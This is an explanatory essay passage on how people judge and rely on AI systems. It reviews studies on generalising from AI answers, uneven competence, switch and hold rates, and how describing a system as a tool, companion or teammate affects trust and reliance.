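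If the agent does well on the similar jobs and badly on the others, the company has found roughly where the agent's ability ends. If it does well on all ten, the company has only weak evidence of breadth, because an agent that fails on a quarter of unfamiliar jobs would still complete ten of them without a failure about once in 18 tries.

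## Deciding how far to rely on the system for a given task

Users rarely have test results for the task they want done, so they judge the system by other tasks they have seen it do. A manager who has watched an agent fix a difficult bug in the billing software may let it add up a customer's refunds without checking the result, because addition is much easier than programming.

If an AI system is seen as a general intelligence, its success at a hard task suggests that it can also do an easier one. This inference usually works for people. An accountant who can restructure a company's debts can almost certainly total a column of figures, since she had to learn addition first. Applied to an AI system, the inference relies on the assumptions that one broad ability produces both results and that the system is most reliable at the tasks people find easy. Seeing the system as a tool involves neither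 assumption, just as someone who sees a pocket calculator find a cube root doesn't expect it to translate a letter.

### How people generalise from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) made the first large measurement of this kind of inference. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people use what they have seen a model do to judge how it will do on another question.

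The researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from chemistry and law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements. They named no particular model, so the judgements reflect beliefs about language models in general.

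Most people did not change their estimate when the pairs of questions were chosen at random. To find more informative pairs, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which ones would change people's minds, and then showed participants more of those. The data therefore don't measure how often people generalise in everyday use. BERT did predict participants' responses fairly well. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, it correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a changed belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, which suggests that failures affect people more than successes do.

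#### Why a more capable model could do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. After trying both, a user correctly decides to use the first only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics.

If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model answers 100 and gets them all right, while the second answers 300 and gets 200 right. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it also gives the user 100 wrong answers. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good.

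The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models. They used BERT to estimate how confident people would be in each answer after seeing one other answer, and compared that confidence with whether the model was right. A model scored well if people would be confident in its right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones. To represent harmful errors, they gave wrong answers more weight. A user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer in effect gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one.

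| Confidence the user requires | Weight of a wrong answer | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when errors mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

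The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. When wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about a model's wrong answers. On that reading, people would be about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in those of Alpaca, a much weaker model. The score also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, so it measures how well people foresee errors rather than how many they encounter. Someone who asked both models the same questions would still get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. The confidence figures are also BERT's estimates, not measurements of what participants believed about these models.

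All eight models and their particular mistakes are now out of date, but the imaginary example still applies to any model whose successes lead people to give it work it cannot do.

A small comparison in the same paper helps explain why people guess badly. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether they came from people or language models. Their confidence matched the people's later performance better than the models'. Because the answers were unlabeled, beliefs about AI can't be the whole explanation. Participants seem to have expected a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which the models did not have.

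#### Expecting an AI to be good at everything

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier, smaller experiment that compared people's expectations of AI with their expectations of other people. In it, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic.

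Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than they did, and another person to score 0.8 points more. Other participants, who learned the true scores after each set, still expected an AI's abilities on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real pattern was similar for both. Kelly and colleagues call this expectation a "general intelligence" bias. These participants noticed some differences between topics, but after 16 rounds of feedback they still underestimated how uneven the AI's scores were.

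Trivia questions are very different from office work, and a survey today might find different expectations because people have had more practice with chatbots. But these results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues. Users do distinguish between tasks, though often not sharply enough. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that general-purpose models can create an "illusion of universal competence", which hides their weakness in particular fields.

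### Why competence is uneven

Even professionals can misjudge which tasks suit a system. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 realistic tasks within the model's ability, including work on new products, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that were more than 40% higher in quality.

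The researchers also set a business case, chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, that required people to combine a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. According to an online summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of those without AI got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. Because of how the case was chosen, the result shows how much misplaced reliance can reduce accuracy, but not how often a consultant would meet such a case. The result also comes from GPT-4, which is long out of date.

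Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Later models have moved the boundary, but mixed benchmark results for 2026 models indicate that it is still jagged.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains why an average score can mislead users of such a system. He compares tasks to positions along a bridge. At each pylon the model knows the answer, and between pylons it estimates from the nearest ones, so its error is greatest in the middle of a long span. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. Their average length is 5 metres, but 80% of the bridge's length is made up of long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone crossing the bridge who considers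 anything over 6 metres unsafe would be wrong to rely on the average of 5.

In this model, doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every error gets smaller, but the person still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. A user who can see where the pylons are can rely on the AI for the short spans and work alone on the long ones, and so benefit even from an AI that is too unreliable to use blindly. But Gans finds that users learn the positions slowly when tasks differ in many ways.

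The 6.8-metre figure holds only if users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. Developers have good reason to train models on what customers ask for most, so common tasks probably lie on short spans. If so, an average score will mislead people with unusual work more than people with ordinary work. Gans offers a theory and does not measure how uneven any real system is.

A system can perform very well on average and still make large errors on particular inputs, as *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) shows for small neural networks. On ordinary inputs, the networks' average error was more than thirty times smaller than the researchers' limit. On some inputs constructed for the study, their predicted probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points, partly because they had unevenly learned an intermediate quantity that the task required. Large language models may fail for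 other reasons, since researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires of them.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) proposes that large models lack some of the abilities that accompany skill in people. In one of its examples, a model kept failing at a problem about chess endgames, although it could have written a short program to check the positions it proposed. A person who could write that program would probably have noticed the repeated failures and written it. The proposal is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why a model's success at programming is poor evidence that it will check its own work.

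### How people react to mistakes

Users can also rely on a system too little, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in experiments with numerical estimates. The findings are compatible, because people who appreciate an algorithm's advice before they see it make mistakes may turn against it afterwards.

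Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that both reactions may come from judging an AI by what people find difficult. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to a group of people. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people averaged 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on problems people found easy than on the others. Participants in a later experiment still expected it to do better on the easy ones. They lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

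Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether people would correct this expectation with experience. They selected easy and hard problems. Humans succeeded on the easy ones 78% of the time and on the hard ones 23% of the time, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or the AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then chose a policy for ten more problems of each type.

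When the AI had a name and other human-like features, 55% of participants found the best policy and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers described it as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% gave it every problem. Each group had fewer than 60 people. Giving the AI all 20 final problems lowered the expected number of correct answers only from 14.4 to 13.2, and people might learn faster when mistakes have larger consequences.

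Foolish-looking errors put people off a chatbot for parents in a field experiment. Every participant saw useless answers, but some participants saw answers that were further off the subject. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a parent who asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but advice on baby food seems much stranger. Of those who saw the more reasonable errors, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so some of the people put off by its errors may have rejected a system that would have helped them.

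A more recent experiment did not find this effect on what people were willing to pay. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if correct.

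The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could have missed a smaller one.

A person who cared only about average winnings and judged the tool by its record alone would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Those who saw few errors bid far less than the record justified. They had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted their ability to do it well.

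Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an AI that is unlike a human as long as they can tell where it fails. Their example is a calculator, which people use without hesitation. In their experiment, the failures followed a simple rule, so participants could see the pattern. A chatbot's mistakes seldom follow such an obvious rule, and a deployer may have to test the system to find any pattern.

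### Two measures of appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on a system appropriately, a deployer needs three things for each case: the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final decision. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use them, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- The **switch rate**, or relative AI reliance, covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
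- The **hold rate**, or relative self-reliance, covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone whose switch rate and hold rate are both 100% has followed the AI exactly when it could help. A high switch rate with a low hold rate indicates over-reliance, and the reverse indicates under-reliance. Neither rate includes cases in which the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at first, because those cases don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

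How often a person agrees with the AI cannot replace the two rates. Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with the AI on 20 cases, and the AI is right in ten of them. Ana follows it in those ten, while Ben follows it in the ten where it is wrong. Both switch to the AI's answer in half the cases, but Ana gets all 20 right and Ben gets none. The reversal rate in the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues has the same limitation.

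Accuracy is more informative but can still hide a serious fault, as the example below shows. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 10 reported the switch rate and 9 reported the hold rate.

#### A worked example

Imagine a person who decides 100 cases of each of two tasks and is right on 65 of each without help. The AI is right on 80 cases of task A and 50 of task B:

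| First judgements | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 35 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 20 |

Assume that people keep their answer when both are right, and that nobody finds the right answer when both are wrong. The number of correct final decisions is then:

both right + switch rate × only the AI right + hold rate × only the person right

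A cautious user has a switch rate of 60% and a hold rate of 80%. They get 55 + 15 + 8 = 78 right on task A and 35 + 9 + 24 = 68 on task B. A user who assumes the AI is generally competent has a switch rate of 100% and a hold rate of 20%. They get 55 + 25 + 2 = 82 right on task A, but only 35 + 15 + 6 = 56 on task B.

The user who assumes general competence makes 4 more correct decisions than the cautious user on task A and 12 fewer on task B. On task B, this user makes 56 correct decisions with the AI, nine fewer than the 65 they would have made alone. Assuming general competence gives better results overall only if more than three quarters of the work is task A. Someone who saw only task A would probably conclude that the cautious user was wasting good advice.

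The best policy, which neither user follows, is to be confident on task A and cautious on task B. This would give 82 + 68 = 150 correct decisions out of 200, compared with 146 for caution on both and 138 for confidence on both.

The same figures show that accuracy can mislead. A third user, with a switch rate of 92% and a hold rate of zero, would also get 78 right on task A, as many as the cautious user. But this user gives up every right answer the AI disputes, and would get only about 49 right on task B.

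### Testing reliance on one's own task

The example suggests a test that a deployer can run before it decides how far people should rely on a system:

1. **Define one task.** "Decide whether this refund request meets our policy" is narrow enough, while "help with customer service" covers many tasks that need separate tests.
2. **Take a sample of real cases.** About 100 recent ones, chosen at random, are a reasonable start. The deployer should add a separate batch of rare cases in which a mistake would be expensive, and establish the right answers independently of the AI.
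3. **Record the person's judgement first.** The people who normally do the work should commit themselves to an answer before they see the AI's. Without this record, the deployer cannot tell whether someone followed good advice or already knew the answer.
4. **Show the AI's answer and record the final decision.** The AI should run as it does in daily use.
5. **Sort the cases and calculate both rates.** The deployer can then compare the final decisions with what the person and the AI would each have achieved alone.
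6. **Set a rule for the task.** On a task like A, people might accept the AI's answer unless they have a definite reason not to. On a task like B, they might keep their own answer unless the AI points to something they can verify.
7. **Repeat the test after each change of model.** The same applies after a change to the instructions or surrounding software.

If some errors are much more serious than others, the deployer should add up the harm they cause, not just count them. A policy that makes 18 errors in 100 decisions may be worse than one that makes 22 if the 18 include the most serious ones. The deployer should also take into account the time people spend checking.

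The deployer can also withhold the AI's advice on types of case where the AI does badly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes work by Noti and Chen, who designed an AI system to give advice only when it was likely to help. People made better decisions with it than with a system that always gave advice. On task B, people would then not have to resist the AI on the types of case it usually gets wrong, but the deployer has to know in advance which types those are.

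The records make the test easier to repeat. When the supplier releases a new model, the deployer can run it on the stored cases and compare its answers with people's first judgements, which are already on record. This shows how often only the AI, or only the person, would now be right. It doesn't show whether people will notice the new model's mistakes, so the deployer still needs a new session with people to measure the switch and hold rates. A better model may make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to spot, in which case its accuracy would rise while people's hold rate fell.

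#### Ways the test can mislead

The two rates are often based on few cases, even when the sample looks large. On task A, only ten of the 100 cases count towards the hold rate. If the cautious user holds firm in eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. That range is too wide for the deployer to conclude much, so they should add cases in which the AI is wrong. Those cases should count only towards the hold rate, since including them in the accuracy figure would make the AI look less accurate than it is.

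Averages can also hide differences between people. If half the staff always switch to the AI's advice and the other half never do, the average switch rate is 50%, although nobody switches half the time. Those who always switch need help spotting the AI's errors, while those who never switch need a reason to consider its advice.

A test in which people write down their own answer before seeing the AI's may overstate how well they will resist bad advice in practice. Writing an answer makes them think about the case, and they may then want to defend their answer. In daily work, they may read the AI's answer first and never form their own. The deployer can check for this by watching a sample of ordinary work that includes some known errors.

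The answer key may be wrong. If the deployer uses past staff decisions as the key, it will mark the AI wrong whenever it disagrees with the staff, even when the staff made the error. This makes people's resistance to the AI look wiser than it was. It would help to have a second expert examine the cases where the AI and the key disagree.

The AI may give a right answer with a wrong explanation. Raees and Papangelis cite work by Morrison and colleagues that adds this possibility to the two measures. An employee who approves the correct refund for a false reason the AI gave counts as having relied on it appropriately, but may apply the same reason to the next customer. If staff will reuse the AI's explanations, the deployer has to score them separately from its answers.

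Some tasks have no agreed right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is harder to detect when people ask for advice on life choices, creative work or ethical questions. A deployer could ask experts which answers are clearly unacceptable and measure how often users reject them, but it would learn little about whether users rely too much on the other answers.

Published rates are a poor substitute for running the test. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. A novice may accept bad advice that an experienced refunds clerk would reject, but the clerk may dismiss good advice because she trusts her own judgement.

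## Choosing how to describe the system to users

Once a deployer has set a rule for each task, it has to tell users what the rules are. Users will also hear about the system from the product page, the welcome screen, the training course and the manager who announces it. A company worried about over-reliance might tell its refunds staff that the new assistant is "just a tool", hoping they will check its work, while one worried that nobody will use the assistant might call it a "teammate".

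Experiments on how AI systems are described to users have measured what people believe about a system, how much they say they trust it, and what they do with its answers. A description can change one of these without changing the others, so a writer who wants to change how people use the answers needs evidence from experiments that measured use.

### Early experiments on expectations

In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues compared metaphors for a conversational agent. People were more willing to try an agent when the metaphor suggested high competence. But after using one, they rated it higher if the metaphor had suggested low competence, even though the agents performed equally well. Describing a system as highly competent may therefore attract users but leave them less satisfied with it.

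In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told each participant that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. All participants used the same chatbot, but those who expected it to care found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

Both experiments tested people on an unfamiliar product, so they had little to go on except the description. Many people now have months or years of experience with chatbots. The results are also mostly ratings, and someone can rate an adviser highly without following its bad advice.

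### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* is the most direct test of the word "tool". Chen and colleagues randomly assigned US adults with no computing background to watch either no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions.

In November 2024, 470 people rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. They also answered single questions about trust and other attitudes. In August 2025, 604 new participants answered factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. The researchers measured trust only in 2024 and reliance only in 2025, so they could not compare the two in the same person.

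| Outcome | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Mental capacities, from 1 to 7 | 2.76 after the companion video, 2.40 in the other groups |
| Belief | Human-likeness, from 1 to 7 | 2.62 after the companion video, 2.15 in the other groups |
| Stated trust | "I trust the results from LLMs", from 1 to 7 | 4.77 after the tool video, 4.31 after the companion video, the other groups in between |
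| Confidence | Ability to get a model to do what one wants, from 1 to 7 | 5.39 after the tool video, 5.15 after the machine video, 4.70 with no video |
| Behaviour | Agreement with Theta, all answers | 76% with no video, 75% machine, 74% tool, 77% companion |
| Behaviour | Agreement with Theta, self-contradictory answers | 57% after the machine video, 62% across all groups |

The companion video changed beliefs beyond what its narrator claimed, since the effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the narrator had mentioned. The video raised ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not bodily ones. A rating of 2.15 is near the bottom of the scale, so most viewers still denied that a language model has feelings, though a little less firmly.

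#### What the tool video did

People who watched the tool video trusted language models more than those who watched the companion video. People who saw no video scored between the two groups, so the companion video may have lowered trust rather than the tool video raising it. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that the word "tool" makes people wary.

The script suggests why. The narrator calls language models versatile and lists uses that range from writing poems to analysing health records. He or she then recommends being specific, asking again if the answer is unsatisfactory, and building on earlier messages. These three tips help users get more useful answers, but none is about checking whether the answers are true.

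The video therefore used the word "tool" but gave an impression of very broad ability, and it did not include any tasks that language models are unsuited to. A video that listed such tasks might have had a different effect, but the experiment did not test one.

The tool video made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. But in the 2025 experiment, people who had watched it followed Theta about as often as people who had watched nothing, so calling the system a tool did not by itself make them more careful. A training department that asked staff only how confident they felt would still count the video as a success.

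#### What people did with Theta's answers

Each participant answered eight two-choice questions, each after reading a paragraph of about 100 words from Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. According to one paragraph, people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, the Jamaican government has completely banned diving there, and tour companies offer dives.

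Participants agreed with Theta about three quarters of the time in all four groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues did not find that the companion video increased reliance, although some online summaries claim that it did. The gap between its viewers and people who saw no video was less than one percentage point.

Only the machine video affected behaviour. It explains that a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. Each person saw four such answers, so the difference is about one fewer accepted answer for every five people. The same viewers agreed with 87% of the consistent answers, so the video had not made them suspicious of every answer. Learning how the model produces text may have made them more likely to see a contradiction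 as a fault.

In the 2024 experiment, viewers of the machine video also took a short quiz on how language models work. If the researchers repeated the quiz in 2025, it could have contributed to the effect along with the video's explanation.

Rejecting contradictory answers did not help participants in this experiment, because the researchers had made those answers right as often as consistent ones. Participants chose the correct answer about 45% of the time in both cases. In ordinary use, a contradiction means that at least one statement is false, so noticing contradictions is probably a useful habit. But users also need to catch wrong answers that contain no contradiction. Participants accepted 85% of Theta's consistent answers, half of which were wrong.

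#### Why beliefs had so little effect on behaviour

People who attributed more cognitive capacity to language models followed Theta more often, while attributing emotions to the models made no detectable difference. Perceived intelligence also predicted advice-taking in the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues.

The link was weak, though. In the statistical model, each additional point on the seven-point cognitive scale multiplied the odds of agreeing with Theta by about 1.18, which would raise a 75% chance of agreeing to about 78%. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by only about half a point, so even if the beliefs fully caused the reliance, it should have increased agreement by roughly one and a half percentage points. Each group's confidence interval extended about five points either side, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

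Working with Theta also lowered people's ratings of cognitive capacities. Among people who had watched the companion video, the average was 5.83 for those who gave ratings before working with Theta and 5.41 for those who gave them afterwards. Among viewers of the tool video, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. Eight questions with a flawed assistant lowered ratings by about half a point in both groups, roughly as much as the companion video had raised them, but the gap between the groups did not shrink. Seeing a product make mistakes may change users' beliefs about as much as a description on a welcome screen does.

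### Whether human-like wording matters

Critics often object to phrases such as "the model understands" because they expect them to make readers overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this expectation on 815 US adults with no background in computer science.

Most participants read seven or eight pages of article excerpts about language models or about recommendation systems, which suggest products or films. The researchers prepared two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, readers of one version were told that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the other were told that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI.

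Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether people will lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers turned the answers into 13 measures and compared the two versions by how much each measure changed.

#### How a result can support "no effect"

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to establish that wording has no effect. A result that is not significant could mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to find one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

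- **No effect.** The true difference between the human-like and plain versions is zero.
- **Some effect.** The true difference could be in either direction, and its likely size follows a bell curve centred on zero. The researchers set the standard deviation of the curve at one eighth of the scale's width, which is half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

A Bayes factor of 6 in favour of no effect means that the observed data were six times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. It doesn't mean that "no effect" is six times as likely to be true, because that also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. The researchers treated factors below 3 as inconclusive, those from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and those above 10 as strong evidence.

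When the texts on language models and recommendation systems were combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave moderate evidence of no effect, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The other measure, on whether AI will teach as well as human teachers, was inconclusive.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the effect size the researchers assumed. They repeated the analysis separately for each technology, which gave 26 comparisons. Under the original assumption, 17 of these favoured no effect. When they halved the expected size, only 5 did and the other 21 were inconclusive. The experiment is reasonable evidence against an effect of about half a point on a five-point scale, but much weaker evidence against an effect of a quarter of a point. Hou and colleagues accept that a small effect could matter if people meet such language for years.

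#### The text about dangers

The articles about dangers lowered readers' average view of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32. But the average view of AI's effect on society rose by 0.13 points after both versions of the text about language models.

The researchers had no control group for the articles on dangers, so they compared those readers only with their own earlier answers. Answering the same question twice is still unlikely to explain the fall in these readers' opinions of AI's effect on society, because opinions rose slightly in all four other groups. One reading can therefore change people's minds, but the articles' claims about AI affected readers much more than the choice of verbs did.

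Hou and colleagues also report that people who had read about dangers used more human-like language when they later described a chatbot in their own words. This result is less secure. They call the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor is 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds.

None of the 13 measures concerns trust in a particular product or reliance on its answers. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nanna Inie and colleagues in which human-like descriptions did not affect overall trust in an AI system. A writer may still prefer "the model produces an answer" to "the model thinks of an answer" because it is more accurate. But an editor who removes every human-like verb from the help pages has no good reason to expect users to check more of the system's work.

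### Describing autonomy, learning, values and roles

A description can also emphasize one feature of a system instead of saying what kind of thing it is. Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025), in *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, ran an online experiment with 592 people about AI support for choices under dynamic electricity tariffs, whose prices change over time. They kept the facts the same but described the system's autonomy and ability to learn in either positive or negative terms.

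Positive descriptions of the system's ability to learn raised trust, while positive descriptions of its autonomy reduced reliance. The reduction in reliance did not depend on trust, so a company that tested its advertising with a trust questionnaire could miss that customers were becoming less willing to use the system. Reliance may have fallen because praise for a system's independence reminds people that they would be giving up control but would still have to pay the bill. Whether the lower reliance was an improvement depends on how good the system's recommendations were.

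In the statistical analysis, trust accounted for the whole connection between the description of learning and reliance. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of descriptions because Strunk and colleagues could randomly assign a description but not a level of trust, so another attitude that accompanies trust might explain the connection.

#### Telling people about an AI's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 149 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave, while GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. Some of them first saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions about topics such as family, trust and religion.

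In the group that showed the clearest effect, the AI wrote 24% of the final text, compared with 36% in the group that saw no chart. These participants accepted individual suggestions almost as often but added more words of their own. They also gave more personal details when they wrote about food and holidays. Requests for leave stayed vague in every group, perhaps because writers have less to add to them.

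Gao and colleagues report that showing the values reduced reliance by 20% on average across three versions of the experiment, but the reduction was significant in only one. In that version, people completed a questionnaire about their own values after they wrote, while the comparison group completed it before. Answering it first could have tired the comparison group and made them readier to accept suggestions. When everyone completed the questionnaire first, showing the values had a smaller effect that was not significant.

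The significance test also appears to treat each person's two texts as if different people wrote them. Someone who accepts many suggestions in one text will probably do so in the next, so the result looks more certain than it is. The finding is promising enough to justify repeating the study, but a deployer should not yet rely on it.

The chart also raises a problem of honesty. Most of the suggestions participants saw were neutral towards the values in the chart, so they learned little from it about the text in front of them. The chart made people write more for themselves, but that would not justify a company in presenting such a chart as a description of its product.

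#### "Teammate" as a description

The word "teammate" has different effects depending on whether users choose it themselves. In a survey of 751 US employees who used AI at least once a week, those who saw it more as a teammate were also more accepting of it. They may have chosen the word because the system already worked well for them.

When researchers assigned a system's label in written scenarios, people attributed more mind to a "teammate" than to a system with a less collaborative label such as "tool". People who attributed more mind to the system tended to accept it more, but among people who attributed equal amounts of mind to it, the "teammate" label was associated with lower acceptance on some measures. Participants only read about the system and reported their attitudes, so the results don't show whether staff would check its work less if it were called a teammate rather than a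 tool. The more extreme label "AI employee" also raises the question of who is responsible for mistakes.

### Why the results differ

The length of a message explains little about its effect. People watched the companion video for less than five minutes, while Hou's participants read several pages, yet the video had the clearer effect. A more likely explanation is what the messages claimed. The video's narrator compares talking to a language model with talking to a close friend who "truly cares about you", whereas Hou's human-like articles made the same claims as the plain versions.

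The effect of a description also depends on which outcome is measured. A video's claim that a model understands people is likely to affect how viewers rate the model's understanding immediately afterward. The claim is less closely related to their opinion about whether AI will replace doctors, and even less to whether they follow an answer about Port Royal, because they also consider the answer itself. In Lee and See's account, several steps separate a belief from an action, and an effect can weaken at each step.

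The task also affects how much behaviour can change. Theta's users mostly did not know the answers and had no sources to check, so even a sceptic could do little but guess, whereas someone writing about a favourite food can always use their own memories. Repeating Chen's experiment with a task that lets people check an answer with a minute's effort would be useful, since that is closer to the choice a refunds clerk makes.

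Descriptions may have less effect on experienced users, though none of these experiments tested this directly. The 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week. If infrequent users hardly changed their behaviour after watching a video, heavy users might change theirs even less, because they have more experience of their own to judge chatbots by.

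### What a writer can justify

A writer of product text or training material should describe the system's tasks and their limits before choosing a general label. The table compares some likely phrases for the refunds assistant with more useful ones. The details in the last column are invented, and a real deployer would take them from its own tests.

| Draft text | What the experiments support | A better version |
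|---|---|---|
| "Remember, it's just a tool." | No sign that the word makes users check more | "It drafts a decision from the order record. It cannot see phone calls, so check the call log before you refuse a refund." |
| "A versatile assistant for all your work" | The tool video made a similar claim, and its viewers were no more careful than people who saw no video | "Use it for refunds under £200. We have not tested it on complaints or legal claims." |
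| "Meet your new AI teammate." | People attribute more mind to the system, and some measures of acceptance may fall | "The refunds assistant is available from Monday." |
| "It predicts text, so it can make mistakes." | An explanation of prediction slightly reduced agreement with contradictory answers | "If two parts of its answer disagree, ignore the decision and open the order yourself." |
| "It works completely on its own." | Praise for autonomy can reduce reliance | "It approves refunds under £20 without asking. You approve the rest." |

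The versions in the last column have not themselves been tested in an experiment. The case for them is that they give users information they can act on and remain accurate even if nobody's behaviour changes. Usefulness and accuracy are a better basis for product text than a hoped-for psychological effect. They also rule out telling customers that a chatbot cares about them to make them more loyal.

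Accuracy figures are useful, but a writer should give them for each task separately. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which information about a system's accuracy increased reliance. In the worked example, an average of 65% would make the AI sound worse than it is on task A and better than it is on task B, so users could rely on the AI too little for A and too much for B.

It makes sense to state each of the system's limits beside the task it applies to. Chen and colleagues measured the effects of their videos straight after people watched them, so a company can't assume that a training video shown in January will still affect decisions in June. A note about the call log is more likely to help if it appears beside the button that refuses a refund. The system's name, wording and manner will also influence users, and a careful training course may achieve little if the product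 gives a different impression every day.

A deployer can test two versions of its text by giving each to a different group of staff and comparing the groups' switch and hold rates. A small test will detect only large effects. Suppose staff who read the old text follow 62% of the assistant's wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 57%, the deployer would need about 1,500 judgements of wrong answers for each version. For a fall to 42%, it would need only about 95. Both figures assume independent judgements, so the deployer would need more if each employee makes several.

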